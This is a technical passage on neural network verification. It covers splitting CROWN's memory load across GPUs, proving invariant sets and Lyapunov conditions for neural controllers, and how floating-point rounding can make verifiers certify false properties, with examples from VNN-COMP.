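GPU verification is limited by memory, because the weights, the matrices of the backward pass and the slopes for every case in the batch must all fit on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from training large models to divide the load between two GPUs.

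In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores part of every weight matrix and does part of every product. The test network had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, or more than a billion weights. CROWN used 26.8 GB of memory on a single GPU and 13.5 GB on each of two. But in deeper networks, neither GPU has all the information needed to bound the hidden neurons by backward passes, and exchanging it would undo much of the memory reduction. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for those neurons instead. This moved the output bounds by between 2 and 6 units with two pairs of divided layers, and by more than 700 with three pairs, which left the bounds valid but useless.

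Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each GPU fetches the complete matrix for a layer just before using it and deletes it afterwards. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are bitwise identical to those from a single GPU. On wide, fully connected networks, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. It also works with branch and bound, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet from the competition.

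The savings are smaller in branch and bound, where slopes α, rather than weights, take up most of the memory. Each unstable neuron has its own slopes for every output and every case. Dividing the slopes between GPUs is the obvious next step, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave it for future work.

### A use in control

Control engineers need guarantees about the combined system of a network and the machine it steers. One such guarantee is a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains no dangerous states, a system that starts there stays safe.

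For a system that acts in discrete time steps, it is enough to prove that every state in the set leads to a state in the set. A verifier can check this by treating the controller and the machine's equations as one computation graph. Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is 1.5x + u, and the controller is a small ReLU network computing u = max(−x, 0) − max(x, 0). Without the controller, x would grow by half at every step. We want to prove that x never leaves [−1, 1].

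Interval arithmetic bounds 1.5x by [−1.5, 1.5] and u by [−1, 1], so it allows the next state to be anywhere in [−2.5, 2.5]. This fails because it ignores that the controller pushes against x. CROWN keeps the connection. Both neurons have the range [−1, 1], so their upper lines have slope ½, and CROWN gives their lower lines slope 1. The next state is then at most

1.5x + ½(1 − x) − x = ½.

By symmetry, the next state is at least −½, so it lies in [−½, ½]. This interval is inside [−1, 1], so one pass in each direction proves the set invariant.

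α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but invariant sets in realistic systems are rarely boxes. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) address this by training an invertible network that maps the system's states to new coordinates. They choose a box in the new coordinates and train the network until the box appears invariant. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that it is, and if it succeeds, the inverse network maps the box to a curved invariant set in the original coordinates. The method leaves the controller unchanged, which is necessary when a regulator examines a finished product.

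Song and colleagues found proven sets for all 45 of their test systems. The baseline found none, but they had adapted it from a method for a different problem because no existing method addressed theirs. Any such proof applies to the real machine only if the equations describe it correctly.

Lyapunov functions are another way to get the same kind of guarantee. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state x an energy-like value, and if V falls at every step, the system settles to its resting point. The condition V(next state) < V(x) is a single inequality over a region, so it can be checked as an ordinary verification query. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests this condition on a simulated flying drone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any of the 68, although the network has only 275 parameters.

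### Rounding

All these proofs are about networks that compute with real numbers. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual format on GPUs, keeps 24 significant binary digits and rounds off the rest. Usually the error is tiny, but it is easy to build a network for which it matters. Let the input x lie between 0.9 and 1, and let the network compute

max(x + 16,777,216, 0) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic the output is x, so it is always above ½. The large constant is 2²⁴, and the next single-precision number is 2 higher. Adding x to the constant is rounded back to 2²⁴, so the network outputs 0 for every input in the region.

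CROWN certifies the property anyway, even if it also runs in single precision. Its backward pass adds the two constants first, gets exactly 0, and returns the bound 0.9. The verifier and the network perform the same calculation in a different order, so rounding gives them different results.

Ordinary training would not produce such constants. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when a bound is very close to zero, but this does happen in practice. At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the same answers twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 7 to 58 across six of the seven tools, leaving out SobolBox, which relies on sampling and is unsound by design.

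With a tolerance, a property can be true as stated but false once relaxed, so a tool that proves it and a tool that finds a near-violation can both be right. For 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input region, and they reran each one in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that missed the output condition by no more than 10⁻⁴ earned full points but could not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because their reference run also rounds.

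Switching to a conventional solver wouldn't remove the difficulty. Gurobi also computes in floating point and accepts small violations of its constraints. A solver that works with exact fractions avoids rounding but is much slower.

Outward rounding is a more practical remedy. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which accounts for its own errors and makes its result valid for the network in real arithmetic. In the example above, 0.9 is the correct bound in real arithmetic, but the network still outputs 0 in floating point. To cover the network as it runs, the verifier must also allow for the error in each of the network's operations. The first addition can be off by up to 1, which lowers the bound to −0.1, so the verifier correctly withholds the certificate. DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding in this way.

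Controlling rounding loosens the bounds and adds computation, and it is harder on a GPU, where the order of additions can vary. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on a CPU, although they entered it on a GPU machine in 2026. α,β-CROWN can run in double precision, which makes rounding errors far smaller but doesn't bound them.

Another remedy is a checkable proof, in which the verifier records its splits and the values of α and β it used in each case. A separate, simpler program can then repeat the calculation in exact fractions. Any admissible multipliers give a valid bound, even if the verifier found them with rounded arithmetic. For f > −1.25, the record contains only one split at the second neuron and a slope of 1 at the first, and anyone can check the two resulting inequalities by hand.

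For a large network, the checker must repeat at least one backward pass for each final case, and there may be many thousands of cases. It must also confirm the lower and upper bounds ℓ and u on the hidden neurons. The fractions grow longer with every layer, and the checker can't use a GPU's fast arithmetic. The proof applies only to the network in real-number arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed network needs separate treatment.

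VNN-COMP already requires a tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, but it accepts claims of proof without evidence. Both reports list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, the organisers can catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample or a benchmark's designers have planted one. One benchmark in 2026 contained planted counterexamples that attacks have trouble finding, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that benchmark. The published results count false proofs and invalid counterexamples together, so it is unclear from them which error α,β-CROWN made or whether rounding caused it.
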